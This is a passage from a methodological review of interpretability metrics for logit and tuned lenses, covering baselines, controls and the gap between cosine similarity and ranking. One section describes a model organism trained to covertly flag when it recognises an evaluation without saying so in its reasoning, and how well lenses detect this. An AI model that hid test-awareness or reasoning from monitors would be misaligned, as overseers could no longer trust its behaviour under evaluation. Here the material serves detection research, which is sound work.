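The results didn't depend much on model size or text source. When Yom Din and colleagues plotted precision against relative depth, the curves were very similar across four sizes of GPT-2, but not across two sizes of BERT. When they fitted the maps on Wikipedia and tested them on news, or the reverse, precision at K = 1 fell by 5.5% to 8% of its original value in GPT-2 and changed by about 1% or less in BERT.

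They also tested a practical application called early exit, in which a model stops at an intermediate layer once the lens's top token is far enough ahead of the runner-up. Top-pick precision at K = 1 is the right measure for this because the aim is to output the same token with less computation. At a target of 95% agreement, the fitted map saved an average of 3.3 of the 24 layers in a smaller GPT-2, and the identity saved 1.4. In BERT, they saved 4.8 and 3.5 layers, respectively. Even with the fitted map, GPT-2 had to run more than 20 of its 24 layers on average to match its own final answer 95% of the time.

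In a final set of tests, Yom Din and colleagues used the same score to measure something closer to cause and effect. They replaced one kind of component, such as attention, with a linear approximation in every layer after a certain point, ran the altered model to the end and checked whether its top token had changed. Replacing attention changed the top token less often than replacing the MLPs or the normalisation. Precision in these tests describes how the altered model behaves, whereas a lens's precision score describes how well the researcher's map imitates the model.

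A follow-up suggests that the identity is an easy baseline to beat in early layers. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (Seshadri, 2024) used narrow maps that compress each state to about 1% of its dimensions (from 1,600 numbers to 16 in the 48-layer GPT-2) and then expand it again. With normalisation applied first, these maps had higher precision than the identity through at least the first half of GPT-2, Phi-3 Mini and Llama 2 7B, though lower than the full maps. A lens can therefore improve a lot on the identity while using very little of what the state contains.

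### Surprisal, in two directions

Alongside precision, Yom Din and colleagues reported surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model's final distribution gives to the lens's top token:

surprisal = −log p(top token of q_l)

Top-pick precision uses the rank of the lens's top token in the final output distribution, while surprisal uses that token's probability. In the earlier four-token example, the lens's top token at layer 40 was "France", which ranked third in the final distribution with a probability of 0.04. Top-pick precision at K = 3 is therefore 1. The surprisal is −ln 0.04 ≈ 3.2, which correctly reflects the low probability the model gave "France".

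Seshadri says that he follows Yom Din and colleagues, but describes surprisal the other way round, as the negative logarithm of the probability that the lens gives to the model's final top token:

reversed surprisal = −log q_l(top token of p)

In the same example, the lens gave "Paris" a probability of 0.26, so the reversed surprisal is −ln 0.26 ≈ 1.3. Both numbers are correct, but comparing one paper's 3.2 with the other's 1.3 in a table would be meaningless.

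The original version depends only on which token the lens ranks first, not on how confident the lens is. A lens that copied the final distribution perfectly would score −ln 0.83 ≈ 0.19 here, and no lens could score lower. With the reversed version, a lens that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.99 would score 0.01, which is better than the perfect copy. Reversed surprisal can therefore give a better score to a lens that is more certain than the model it is meant to describe.

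Seshadri's description of precision doesn't have this problem because he reports only whether the two top tokens match, which is the one case where the different formulas agree.

### What disappears when K is fixed

Cutting a ranking off at K discards three kinds of information.

Overlap at K ignores the order within each list. The lists "Paris, Lyon, the" and "the, Lyon, Paris" have an overlap of 1 at K = 3, although only one of the models would answer the question. Top-pick precision and top-K accuracy each track one top token, but don't distinguish second place from Kth place in the other ranking.

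Top-K overlap also ignores probabilities. At K = 50, each shared token adds 0.02 to the score. Suppose the final distribution gives "Paris" a probability of 0.97. A lens whose list contains the other 49 tokens in the final top 50 but not "Paris" scores 0.98, while a lens whose list shares only "Paris" scores 0.02. Most of the score then depends on tokens that the model would almost never produce. A simple remedy is to add up the final probabilities of the tokens in the lens's top K. The first lens would then score at most 0.03, and the second at least 0.97.

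A fixed K causes more problems at some positions than others. "The capital of France is" has one good continuation, while "She bought a" has hundreds, so a list of fixed length includes irrelevant tokens in the first case and omits reasonable ones in the second. Precision-at-K averages badly across search queries for the same reason, since the number of relevant documents varies by query. The list's length could instead vary, for example by using the smallest set of tokens that together have 90% of the final probability.

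Finally, because of the cut-off, a tiny change in logits can affect precision-at-K as much as a large one. If the tenth token has a logit of 4.01 and the eleventh 4.00, a negligible change can swap them and alter the overlap at K = 10 by 0.1. Moving a token from tenth to ten-thousandth place could have the same effect. Rounding alone can also change which tokens make the list. Researchers often run models in bfloat16, a compact number format in which values between 16 and 32 come in steps of 0.125, so tokens can tie exactly and the software breaks the tie arbitrarily.

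### Scores across many values of K

Because any single K is somewhat arbitrary, careful papers report several. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* found the same overall trend in neighbourhood overlap for different values of K. In *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2*, a K of 1,024 gave the widest separation between stable and unstable positions, but other values also separated them. Choosing K to get the widest separation is fine for detecting a difference, but it makes the difference look as large as possible.

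In other cases the choice changes the ranking. Milano and Nolfi compared their agent with several models at four values of K:

| K | BLIP | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek | BERT | CLIP | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.069 | 0.052 | 0.043 | 0.046 | 0.024 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.247 | 0.248 | 0.246 | 0.243 | 0.182 | 0.052 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 0.466 | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.462 | 0.270 | 0.227 | 0.077 |
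| 15 | 0.660 | 0.679 | 0.697 | 0.702 | 0.354 | 0.306 | 0.131 |

BLIP, a model trained on images and captions, was the closest match to the agent at K = 1 but only fourth at K = 15, behind three language models. Its lead at K = 1 may be noise, since the scores varied by 0.02 to 0.03 between training runs. The effect of K on the comparison between BERT and CLIP is less doubtful. At K = 5 BERT's score was about three and a half times CLIP's, while at K = 10 it was only a fifth higher. Reporting only K = 5 would have made CLIP look almost unrelated to the agent.

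A threshold adds another arbitrary choice. Nadaf classed a task as readable by the logit lens if top-10 accuracy exceeded 0.10 at the best layer. With the threshold fixed, increasing K can only add tasks to the readable group.

Gurnee and colleagues avoid choosing one K by plotting pass@k against the logarithm of k and measuring the area under the curve. They scale the area so that a lens that always ranks the intermediate concept first scores 1. To see what this rewards, take a single concept whose best rank at any layer is r, and let k run from 1 to some maximum, k_max. The curve is 0 until k reaches r and 1 from there on, so the scaled area is

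area = 1 − log r / log k_max

or 0 if r is greater than k_max. The score for a set of prompts is the average of these values. On the logarithmic scale, every halving of the rank is worth the same, whether from 100 to 50 or from 2 to 1. On an ordinary scale, the improvement from 100 to 50 would count 50 times as much, and the area would say little about the top of the list, which is the part that people read.

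The result still depends on k_max. Suppose lens A ranks the concept first on half the prompts and 100th on the rest, while lens B ranks it fourth every time.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass@100 | Area up to k = 10 | Area up to k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lens B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Lens A scores higher at k = 1 and on the area up to 10, while lens B scores higher at k = 5 and on the area up to 100. Which one is better depends on how many tokens someone reads. A person who looks only at the top token would prefer A, because that token is right half the time, while one who reads the first five would prefer B, because the concept is always among them.

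## What chance, common tokens and selection can produce

Yom Din and colleagues fitted a map whose top token, in GPT-2's early layers, was among the model's own top ten at 62% or more of the positions tested. A lens that picked tokens at random would get this result 0.02% of the time. But random picking is a very weak baseline, because a lens can score a thousand times higher without using the hidden state at all.

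### Why uniform chance is the wrong baseline

With a vocabulary of V tokens, a random token is among the model's top K with probability K/V. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so at K = 10 the probability is about 0.0002. Top-K accuracy has the same chance level, because K random tokens include the model's top token with probability K/V. Top-K overlap does too, because two random lists share K²/V tokens on average, and dividing by K gives K/V.

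Language models predict some tokens more often than others. If "the" were in the final top ten at 35% of positions in some text (an invented figure), a lens that returned "the" for every state would have a top-pick precision of 0.35 at K = 10, about 1,760 times the uniform chance level.

A fixed list does something similar for top-K overlap. Let f_c be the share of positions at which token c is in the final top K. A lens that always returns the same K tokens has an average overlap of

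(1/K) Σ_c f_c

where the sum runs over the tokens on its list. If the ten tokens on the list have shares that fall from 0.35 for "the" to 0.10 for the last and add up to 2.15, the overlap is 0.215.

The share f_c can only grow with K, so a constant lens also scores higher as K increases. Some of the rise in Yom Din and colleagues' early-layer scores between K = 1 and K = 10 would therefore occur even with a lens whose output did not depend on the state.

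### Better baselines

Each of the following baselines uses a little information that a lens could exploit without decoding anything interesting.

| Baseline | What it returns | What a higher lens score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Constant token | The token most often in the final top K | The lens's choice depends on the input |
| Unigram | The K tokens with the highest average final probability | The same, for scores that compare lists |
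| Bigram | The tokens the model most often predicts after the current token | The lens uses more than the current token |
| Copying | Recent prompt tokens, or whatever followed the current token earlier in the prompt | The lens does more than repeat the prompt |
| Average state | The lens's own output for the layer's average state | The lens's output depends on this particular state |

Researchers should fit these baselines on separate text. They should also count the model's predictions rather than the actual next words, because the lens score measures agreement with the model.

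The **bigram** baseline can be much stronger than the constant one. Suppose the current token is "of" half the time and "San" the other half. The model's top prediction is "the" at 40% of the "of" positions and "Francisco" at 70% of the "San" positions. If its top prediction after "San" is never "the", always guessing "the" scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 at K = 1, while the bigram baseline scores 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55. This baseline matters most in GPT-2's early layers, where the state is still close to the embedding of the current token.

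**Copying** can raise precision-at-K because models often predict words that have already appeared. In a passage about the Louvre, "museum" may be in the final top ten at many positions only because the word is repeated throughout the passage. A lens that returns recent input tokens would match the final top ten at all of those positions.

The full constant part of a tuned lens is A_l μ_l + b_l, where μ_l is the average state. Setting the state to zero is simplest, but it gives only the output of the bias term, softmax(W_U norm(b_l)), and μ_l is usually not zero. The other lenses have no bias term, but they also have a constant part. Applying any lens to μ_l gives a baseline for that lens, which may resemble its normal output in a strongly anisotropic model.

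KL divergence needs a baseline too. The constant distribution q with the lowest average KL(p ‖ q) is the average of the model's final distributions p. Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at half the positions and the reverse at the other half. The average is 0.5 for each token, and its KL divergence from the final output is 0.37 at every position. A lens with a KL divergence of 0.5 on this text would be worse than this constant distribution, which doesn't use the state at all.

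To see how much a lens adds, one can rescale its score so that the baseline becomes 0 and a perfect score stays 1:

adjusted score = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If always predicting "the" also scored 0.35 on Yom Din and colleagues' data, their 62% would become 0.42 after correcting for that baseline. A stricter comparison scores the lens only at positions the baseline gets wrong, because the lens may be getting the same easy positions right as the baseline.

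Chlenski and colleagues found a similar effect when comparing two models instead of two layers. On yes/no questions, the log-odds that Llama 3 8B gave to "yes" accounted for 66% of the variation in GPT-4o's. Among questions with the same correct answer, they accounted for only 42% or 35%, depending on the answer. Much of the apparent match came from both models getting the answer right, not from their being similarly confident.

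### What published scores were compared with

Yom Din and colleagues compared their fitted maps only with the identity map, which is a weak baseline in early layers. In BERT, the identity map's precision in those layers was close to zero, so a lens that always returned one common word would probably have beaten it.

BERT provides a rough baseline of its own. Before the first layer, a map receives only the placeholder, so it can do little more than predict a common word. The lowest early precision, 8%, probably comes from K = 1 at about this depth. By layer 3, precision at K = 1 exceeded 25%. If the 8% does come from there, context added at least 17 percentage points. GPT-2 has no equivalent baseline, because even its earliest map can learn bigrams.

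Some researchers have used more informative comparisons. Dar and colleagues scored random hidden states with the same formula, and Gurnee and colleagues removed the tuned lens's bias to see what remained.

Baselines also matter when researchers use a lens as a yes/no test. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to check whether a model had committed to an answer before stating it in its written reasoning. They counted the model as committed once the lens gave the correct answer's token a probability above 0.3. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the lens and the text agreed on an average of 61.9% of reasoning steps, meaning that both showed the answer or neither did.

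To see what unrelated signals would give, let a be the share of steps at which the text has already stated the answer, and b the share at which the lens registers commitment. Their expected agreement is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If the answer appears in the text only in the last fifth of the steps, a lens that never registers commitment matches the text on 80% of steps, and one that always does matches it on 20%. An average agreement of 61.9% is hard to interpret without a and b.

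A lens can also pass the 0.3 threshold by chance. On a question with two options, a lens that has narrowed the answer down to those options without favouring either gives each a probability of about 0.5. Li and colleagues found stable results for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, but this doesn't rule out the problem because none of those thresholds is higher than 0.5. Their evidence doesn't rely on the threshold alone, though. When they replaced the text of steps written after the apparent commitment, final accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points.

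### How searching creates hits

Suppose a wrong concept has a 1% chance of being in a lens's top k at any one layer. If a researcher checks 60 independent layers and counts a hit at any of them, the chance of at least one false hit is

1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 0.45

Pass@k uses this rule. The 1% is much higher than k/V because a lens tends to rank words of the right kind highly. For example, a prompt that asks about a country may raise the ranks of many country names.

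Layers aren't independent, because successive states share most of the residual stream. If the 60 layers form six groups of ten, and the layers within a group always give the same result, there are only six independent chances of a false hit, and the probability of at least one falls to 1 − 0.99^6 ≈ 0.06. If all 60 layers always agree, the probability is 0.01. However the layers are related, it can't exceed 60 × 0.01 = 0.60. The Bonferroni correction uses this limit by dividing the allowed error rate by the number of comparisons, which is safe but often too strict for correlated layers.

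Shuffling the targets measures how often the whole search produces a hit by chance. The researcher scores each prompt's lens output against the intermediate concept of a different prompt, searching the layers exactly as before. If 12% of these wrong concepts produce a hit at some layer, the chance rate is 0.12. About 13 independent layers would give the same rate, but the researcher can use the result without knowing how many independent layers the search is equivalent to.

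The chance level depends on which wrong concepts are used. Scoring the Louvre prompt against "photosynthesis" gives a very low chance level, because nothing in the prompt suggests plants. "Japan" is the appropriate comparison for the claim that the state contains France, because it tests whether the lens identifies the country or merely shows that the prompt is about countries.

Choosing the best-scoring layer once for all prompts can also overstate that layer's score. Suppose all 60 layers have a true score of 0.50. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.05, and the best of 60 independent layers would typically score about 0.62. With 10,000 prompts, it would score about 0.51. More prompts reduce this error but not the 45% false-hit rate, which comes from searching all the layers again for every prompt.

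Choosing the token position, value of K or intervention strength that gives the largest result can also inflate that result by chance. Li and colleagues removed the answer token's direction from the hidden state at four strengths and reported the one that changed the answer's probability most. The largest of four changes tends to exceed a typical one even for an arbitrary direction, so a control direction should be tested at the same four strengths and its largest change used for comparison.

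### Which words count as a hit

The choice of which words count as hits can affect a result as much as the choice of lens. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) asked whether interpretability methods could detect that a model had recognised a test when it didn't say so. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its written reasoning. The sign gave them a label for each prompt.

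They then applied a J-lens, fitted on the original model, to the trained model's states before the sign appeared. They used the probability the lens gave to certain words to predict whether the sign would appear. They scored these predictions by AUC, the probability that a response with the sign gets a higher score than a response without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

One word list came from Gurnee and colleagues and contained only "fictional" and "simulation". An extended list had more than 40 words, including "test", "exam" and "benchmark". These were the results just before the model began its reasoning:

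| Prompts | Two-word list | Extended list |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench (requests with evaluation cues) | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers (agent tasks with evaluation cues) | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

The lens looks almost useless with the first list and moderately informative with the second, partly because of the words in each. The sign tended to appear on prompts that the original model had described as test-like questions, not on those where it had suspected the user of testing it. "Exam" fits test-like questions better than "fictional" does.

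However, besides changing the word list, the extended version also subtracted the probability of words associated with real use, such as "customer" and "authentic". Donnelly and colleagues used the same four sets of prompts to pick it as the best of 22 combinations of word lists and subtractions, at the strongest of 11 token positions. They had fixed the range of layers in advance, but that still left 242 options. On new prompts, the median would probably be lower than 0.717.

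One study measured part of this selection effect directly for linear probes. It chose a layer for each of 12 directions unrelated to evaluation, using the same procedure as for the real probes. The 95th percentile of these directions' AUCs was 0.692, above the median of 0.661 for the best real probe.

This comparison is too strict in one respect, because 0.692 is a median of percentiles calculated separately for each set of prompts, and a single neutral direction would rarely score that high on several sets at once. It also favors the real probe, which was the best of ten, while the neutral directions were not selected this way. Twelve directions are also too few to estimate a 95th percentile reliably. Even so, 0.661 is clearly less impressive than a comparison with 0.5 suggests. The equivalent control for the lens would be to build 22 readouts from random words and report the best of them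 at the best position.

Another test by Donnelly and colleagues shows why a baseline needs the same freedom as the method to choose the best query. They tested an activation oracle, which is a copy of a model that researchers have trained to answer questions about a hidden state. The best of 18 queries gave the oracle a median AUC of 0.632, and the same query gave 0.362 with the extra training switched off. When they also chose the best of the 18 queries for the version without the extra training, it reached 0.580. This reduced the advantage of the training from 0.270 to 0.052.

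The BBH results also show how a lens can pick up a surface cue. The BBH prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the section sign with an AUC of 0.973. At the first token of the prompt, the extended list scored 0.975 and the two-word list 0.022, which is equivalent to 0.978 with the prediction reversed. So even before the model had read the task, both lists predicted the section sign about as well as the first word did.

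### Controls that can fail

A control is informative if it could have contradicted the claim. **Shuffled prompt–output pairs** are among the cheapest, because they reuse results that the researcher already has. The researcher compares the lens's output on one prompt with the model's final output on another. For top-pick precision, the expected result is

Σ_c g_c f_c

where g_c is the share of positions at which the lens ranks token c first, and f_c is again the share at which c is in the final top K. A lens that always says "the" scores 0.35 with the real pairs and 0.35 with the shuffled ones, so the control exposes it. Shuffling only among positions with the same current token also removes whatever the lens could learn from bigrams.

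**Frequency-matched distractors** test a single concept. For "France", a researcher might choose 99 other country names of similar frequency and check where "France" ranks among the 100. If the names are interchangeable, it will come first 1% of the time. A high rank could still reflect a loose association, because "France" often appears near "Louvre" in ordinary text whether or not the model works out the country. Adding distractors with equally strong ties to the Louvre, such as "sculpture", would test for that association.

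Choosing the layer and K on prompts that are not used for the final score keeps selection error out of that score. A good result on one set of prompts is still not enough, because it may not hold on others. One of Donnelly and colleagues' probes had an AUC of 0.931 on BBH but between 0.443 and 0.494 on the other three sets of prompts.

**A randomly initialised network** serves as a control for whether a score reflects anything the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this control to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction has a unit, called a latent, which is active when the SAE uses that direction. A language model describes the texts that activate a latent, and the latent's score measures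 how well a classifier can use the description to predict which other tokens activate it. A high score is supposed to mean that the latent represents an interpretable feature.

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each model. One version used the weights from before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except the embedding and unembedding. As a further control, they kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, so that the embedding no longer identified the token.

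In Pythia 6.9B, the interpretability scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control with random embeddings stayed near chance. Among smaller models, the trained model was easier to distinguish from the randomised ones. The randomised models also resembled the trained model more than the control in the cosine similarity between original states and SAE reconstructions, so this measure did not reliably distinguish learned from random structure either.

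The scores may be accurate. A random network still represents "dog" and "cat" differently, so a latent can respond to "dog" alone, and a description of it as a "dog" latent will predict its activity well. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and randomised models when they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in the trained model, but was generally lower and did not grow in the randomised models. They claim only that high average scores don't prove that SAEs learn anything beyond what random networks contain.

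Scores that measure agreement with the final output need the same control, because random networks also have a residual stream. If the layers make only small updates to that stream, cosine similarity and top-K overlap can be high even in a network that has learned nothing.

There are two ways to apply the control to a lens. Comparing the random network's intermediate states with its own final output shows how much agreement the architecture produces. Fitting a lens from the random network's states to the trained model's output shows how much agreement fitting alone can produce. Because the random states still identify the current token, the second version should do at least about as well as a bigram baseline, given enough data to fit the lens.

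*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should routinely use controls like these. The title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because the analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

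*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test on a randomly initialised BERT, using 300 sentences from film reviews. The test correlated the main directions of variation at each layer with whether a review was positive, and some correlations were significant at the 5% level. About one in twenty such tests would be significant by chance alone, and correcting for multiple comparisons removes this result. According to the paper, false findings are harder to catch when the effects are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a random network. For example, a probe might succeed on a random network's states because they still contain traces of words like "awful".

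The paper also suggests randomising only one block of layers, using partly trained checkpoints or applying a random rotation to the hidden states. The rotation is a useful control only for some methods. Rotating a state before applying the logit lens destroys its alignment with W_U, so any real match should disappear. But a least-squares map refitted after the rotation undoes it, so the score stays the same. Cosines between states from the same layer don't change either. In these two cases, an unchanged score isn't evidence for or against the original finding.

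### Checks that cannot fail

Some checks succeed whether or not the interpretation is correct. The logit lens matches the final output perfectly at the last layer because the two calculations are identical there. A network with random weights would pass too, so this check can reveal a bug in the code but provides no evidence about an earlier layer such as layer 40.

A gradual rise in agreement towards the last layer is only slightly more informative, because fewer updates remain after each layer. The same is true of a tuned lens that outperforms the logit lens on its own training data, because its training starts from the logit lens. The useful test compares both lenses with a constant lens on new text.

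Agreement between two lenses may also be weak confirmation. Li and colleagues found that the tuned lens and the logit lens gave the same yes/no result at least 99.2% of the time in four settings. The lenses could have disagreed, but two lenses that rarely detected commitment would also agree on nearly every step. Both use the same final normalisation and unembedding, so they can share errors.

### A reporting procedure

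Most papers average their scores over many tokens, but tokens from the same prompt tend to produce similar results. With m tokens per prompt and an average correlation of ρ between their results, the variance of the overall score is larger than it would be for independent tokens by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose a lens scores 0.40 on 100 prompts of 200 tokens each. Treating all 20,000 tokens as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±0.007. If the correlation between tokens in the same prompt (ρ) is 0.1, the variance is 20.9 times larger and the correct interval is about ±0.031.

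Resampling whole prompts accounts for this without an estimate of ρ. The researcher draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, keeps all the tokens in each and recalculates the score. The researcher repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. Chlenski and colleagues drew 1,000 such samples from 3,270 prompts, which they had divided into 27,516 segments. If many prompts come from one template, the researcher should resample templates instead.

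A full report would then follow these steps:

1. **State the claim and the score.** Give the lens, the exact formula, the token position and the target. Say whether the target is the model's own prediction, the correct answer or an intermediate concept, and list every word that counts as a hit.
2. **Make the choices on separate prompts.** Select the layer, K and word list on one set of prompts and report the score on another. Say how many combinations were tried.
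3. **Score simple baselines on the same positions.** Include a constant token, bigrams, copying and the lens's output for the average state. Add any obvious surface cue, such as the first word of the prompt.
4. **Shuffle the targets and repeat the whole search.** With B shuffles, the p-value is one plus the number that score at least as high as the real data, divided by B + 1. Twenty shuffles can therefore give a p-value no lower than 1/21 ≈ 0.048, so a stricter threshold needs more.
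5. **Run the method on a randomly initialised network.** Say which weights were randomised, whether the lens was refitted and which model's output served as the target.
6. **Show all the layers and several values of K.** A peak at one layer is less convincing if its neighbours are at the baseline.
7. **Resample prompts to get an interval for the gain.** In each draw, recalculate both the lens's score and the strongest baseline's, and subtract one from the other. Their separate intervals can overlap even when the lens is consistently better.
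8. **Report the gain next to the raw score.** An invented example would be: "At layer 40, chosen on 200 other prompts, top-10 overlap was 0.52. The bigram baseline scored 0.33, a difference of 0.19 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.23), and shuffled pairs scored 0.21."

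## Why cosine similarity and top-K agreement can contradict each other

Even with good baselines and enough prompts, two states can have a cosine similarity of 0.98 but different top tokens, or a cosine similarity of 0.45 but the same top tokens. Neither result is necessarily an error. Cosine similarity depends on every direction in a state, with larger components counting more, while a token ranking depends only on the directions that separate one token from another.

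### Which directions decide a ranking

Let w_a and w_b be the rows of W_U for tokens a and b. Token a ranks above token b when its logit is higher, which means

(w_a − w_b) · h > 0

This rule assumes that the final normalisation only divides the state by a positive number. RMSNorm also applies learned factors, but one can multiply these into W_U without changing the form of the rule. The same is true of the older LayerNorm, used in GPT-2 and Pythia, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. Some models then add constants that favour certain tokens, so the threshold isn't exactly zero and the length of h also matters.

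Suppose the rows for tokens A and B are w_A = (1, 0.1, 0) and w_B = (1, −0.1, 0). Their difference is (0, 0.2, 0), so only the second coordinate of a state determines which token ranks higher.

| First state | Second state | Cosine similarity | Top tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1, 0) | (10, −1, 0) | 0.98 | A and B |
| (10, 1, 0) | (10, 1, 20) | 0.45 | A and A |

In the top row of the table, nearly all of the cosine similarity comes from the first coordinate, which raises both logits equally. In the bottom row, the states differ only in the third coordinate, which affects neither logit.

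Here the top prediction changes from A to B, but the two are almost tied. After RMSNorm, A has a probability of 0.509 in one state and 0.491 in the other. If the rows were (1, 10, 0) and (1, −10, 0), A's probabilities in the same two states would be 0.97 and 0.03, but the cosine similarity between the states would still be 0.98. With those rows, A would rank first in both (10, 1, 0) and (10, 1, 20), but its probability would be 0.97 in the first and 0.82 in the second, because the large third coordinate makes the second state longer and so normalisation shrinks the other two coordinates more.

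A high enough cosine guarantees that two states rank a pair of tokens in the same order. If s is the cosine between h and w_a − w_b, any state whose cosine with h exceeds √(1 − s²) ranks the two tokens as h does. In the example, s is about 0.1, so the cosine must exceed about 0.995. With s = 0.02, it would have to exceed 0.9998. A top-ten list from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens depends on about 1.3 million such comparisons, one for each pair of a token on the list and a token off it.

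Rescaling coordinates can also change a cosine without changing any ranking. If the states in the example are already normalised, multiplying their second coordinate by 10 and dividing the second column of W_U by 10 lowers the cosine between (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0) from 0.98 to 0 while leaving the logits unchanged. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) recommends relying on quantities that such changes don't affect.

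### How far the scores diverge in real models

The example makes the decisive direction small by design, but Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, found something similar in ten open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Xu ranked the directions of the final hidden state by how far a step along each one moves the logits overall and took the weakest 5%. For 1,024 web documents, Xu replaced the state's component along those directions with its average value and compared the result with random changes of the same length. In every model, the replacement moved the logits less than the random changes did, but the KL divergence from the original prediction was several times as large on average.

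The reason is that the two measures weight pairs of tokens differently. For a small change to the state, with both sums running over all pairs of tokens a and b,

squared logit distance = (1/V) Σ (change in z_a − z_b)²

KL divergence ≈ (1/2) Σ p_a p_b (change in z_a − z_b)²

Here the logits are centred by subtracting their average from each one. The logit distance weights every pair of tokens equally, and almost all pairs consist of implausible tokens, whereas the KL divergence gives most weight to pairs in which both tokens are likely. In Xu's example, "She poured the milk into the", both "cup" and "glass" are plausible next words. If each has a probability of 0.5, raising one logit by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 gives a squared logit distance of 0.02 and a KL divergence of about 0.005. The same change to two very unlikely tokens gives the same logit distance but a KL divergence of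 almost zero.

Xu also measured how much of the difference between the top two tokens' rows lay along the weakest 5% of directions. A random 5% of directions would hold about 5% of the difference's squared length, but these held several times as much. The effect varied a lot between documents. The KL divergence was larger than under random changes in only 47% to 68% of documents, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra prediction error. Xu suggests that similarity measures could miss such differences, but did not test any and studied only the final state.

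Cosine similarity and token rankings are still related. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, collected the final states of 1,024 web passages in each of six open models from 2024. For each passage, they ranked the possible next tokens by probability and compared the passage's state with the states of other passages where each of those tokens ranked first. The less likely the token was for the original passage, the lower the cosine similarity tended to be. States with the same top token were also closer together on average. A high cosine similarity therefore makes the same prediction more likely, but Mudarisov and colleagues stress that geometry explains only part of the variation in outputs.

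They also compared each passage's intermediate states with the final states of all 1,024 passages. From the first layer onwards, a passage's state was closer on average to its own final state than to the other 1,023. But in five of the six models, hundreds of the other final states were still closer than its own by Euclidean distance through much of the network. The count based on cosine similarity often fell earlier. Counting these closer states helps interpret a cosine similarity, because a tiny difference in cosine can mean a large difference in rank.

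In a simplified model, the 1,023 alternatives point in random directions in 4,000 dimensions. If a state has a cosine of 0.01 with its own final state, about 270 of the alternatives (26%) will be closer. At a cosine of 0.05, the expected number is less than one. The two cosines would look almost the same on a graph with an axis from 0 to 1.

### Similar token vectors, different top tokens

Cosines between lenses can be misleading too. Each lens assigns every token a direction in the hidden state, which is that token's row of W_U M_l. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit lens, tuned lens and J-lens at each layer. They averaged the cosine between two lenses' directions for the same token over the whole vocabulary. They also measured how often the lenses had the same top token on ordinary text, and the KL divergence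 between their distributions, averaged over both orderings.

In the first third of the model, the logit lens and tuned lens had a cosine of about 0.9 but almost never agreed on the top token. They disagreed because the tuned lens adds a constant vector, b_l, which the cosine leaves out. Suppose both lenses give "Paris" a score of 2 and "the" a score of 1, and the tuned lens's constant vector then adds 3 to "the". The token vectors still have a cosine of 1, but the top token is "Paris" for the logit lens and "the" for the tuned lens. At these layers, the J-lens vectors occupied only a small part of the space, so they were nearly perpendicular to those of the other two lenses.

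Between about 38% and 58% of the way through the model, the cosine between the J-lens and logit-lens vectors rose from near zero to around 0.7. The two lenses' top tokens still rarely matched, and the KL divergence between their token distributions stayed near its peak. The J-lens has no constant vector, so this disagreement must have another cause.

A cosine of 0.7 is too low to make the two lenses' top tokens agree often. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and each token's two vectors have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.7 but are otherwise random. The two lenses' scores for a state will then have a correlation of about 0.7 across tokens. One lens's top token will typically score about 4.4 standard deviations above average. That token's expected score under the other lens is 0.7 × 4.4 ≈ 3.1 standard deviations above average, and about 100 other tokens will score higher. The two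 top tokens will match only about 5% of the time.

If token vectors were random, two vectors with a cosine of 0.9 would have the same top token about a quarter of the time, so the near-zero agreement between the logit lens and tuned lens needs another cause, such as the constant vector. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real token vectors aren't random and any part that all of a lens's vectors share raises the cosine without affecting the ranking. But it shows that vectors with a high cosine can often have different top tokens when there are thousands of tokens.

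From about 62% of the way through the network, the logit lens and J-lens began to agree more, while the tuned lens still differed from both. In the last few layers, all three converged on every measure. Cosine similarity and top-token agreement can therefore both be near 1 at the end of a network even if they did not rise together.

### Comparing logits instead of states

Researchers sometimes compute the cosine between two sets of logits instead of two hidden states. This includes the effect of W_U, but adding the same number to every logit changes the cosine without changing the probabilities.

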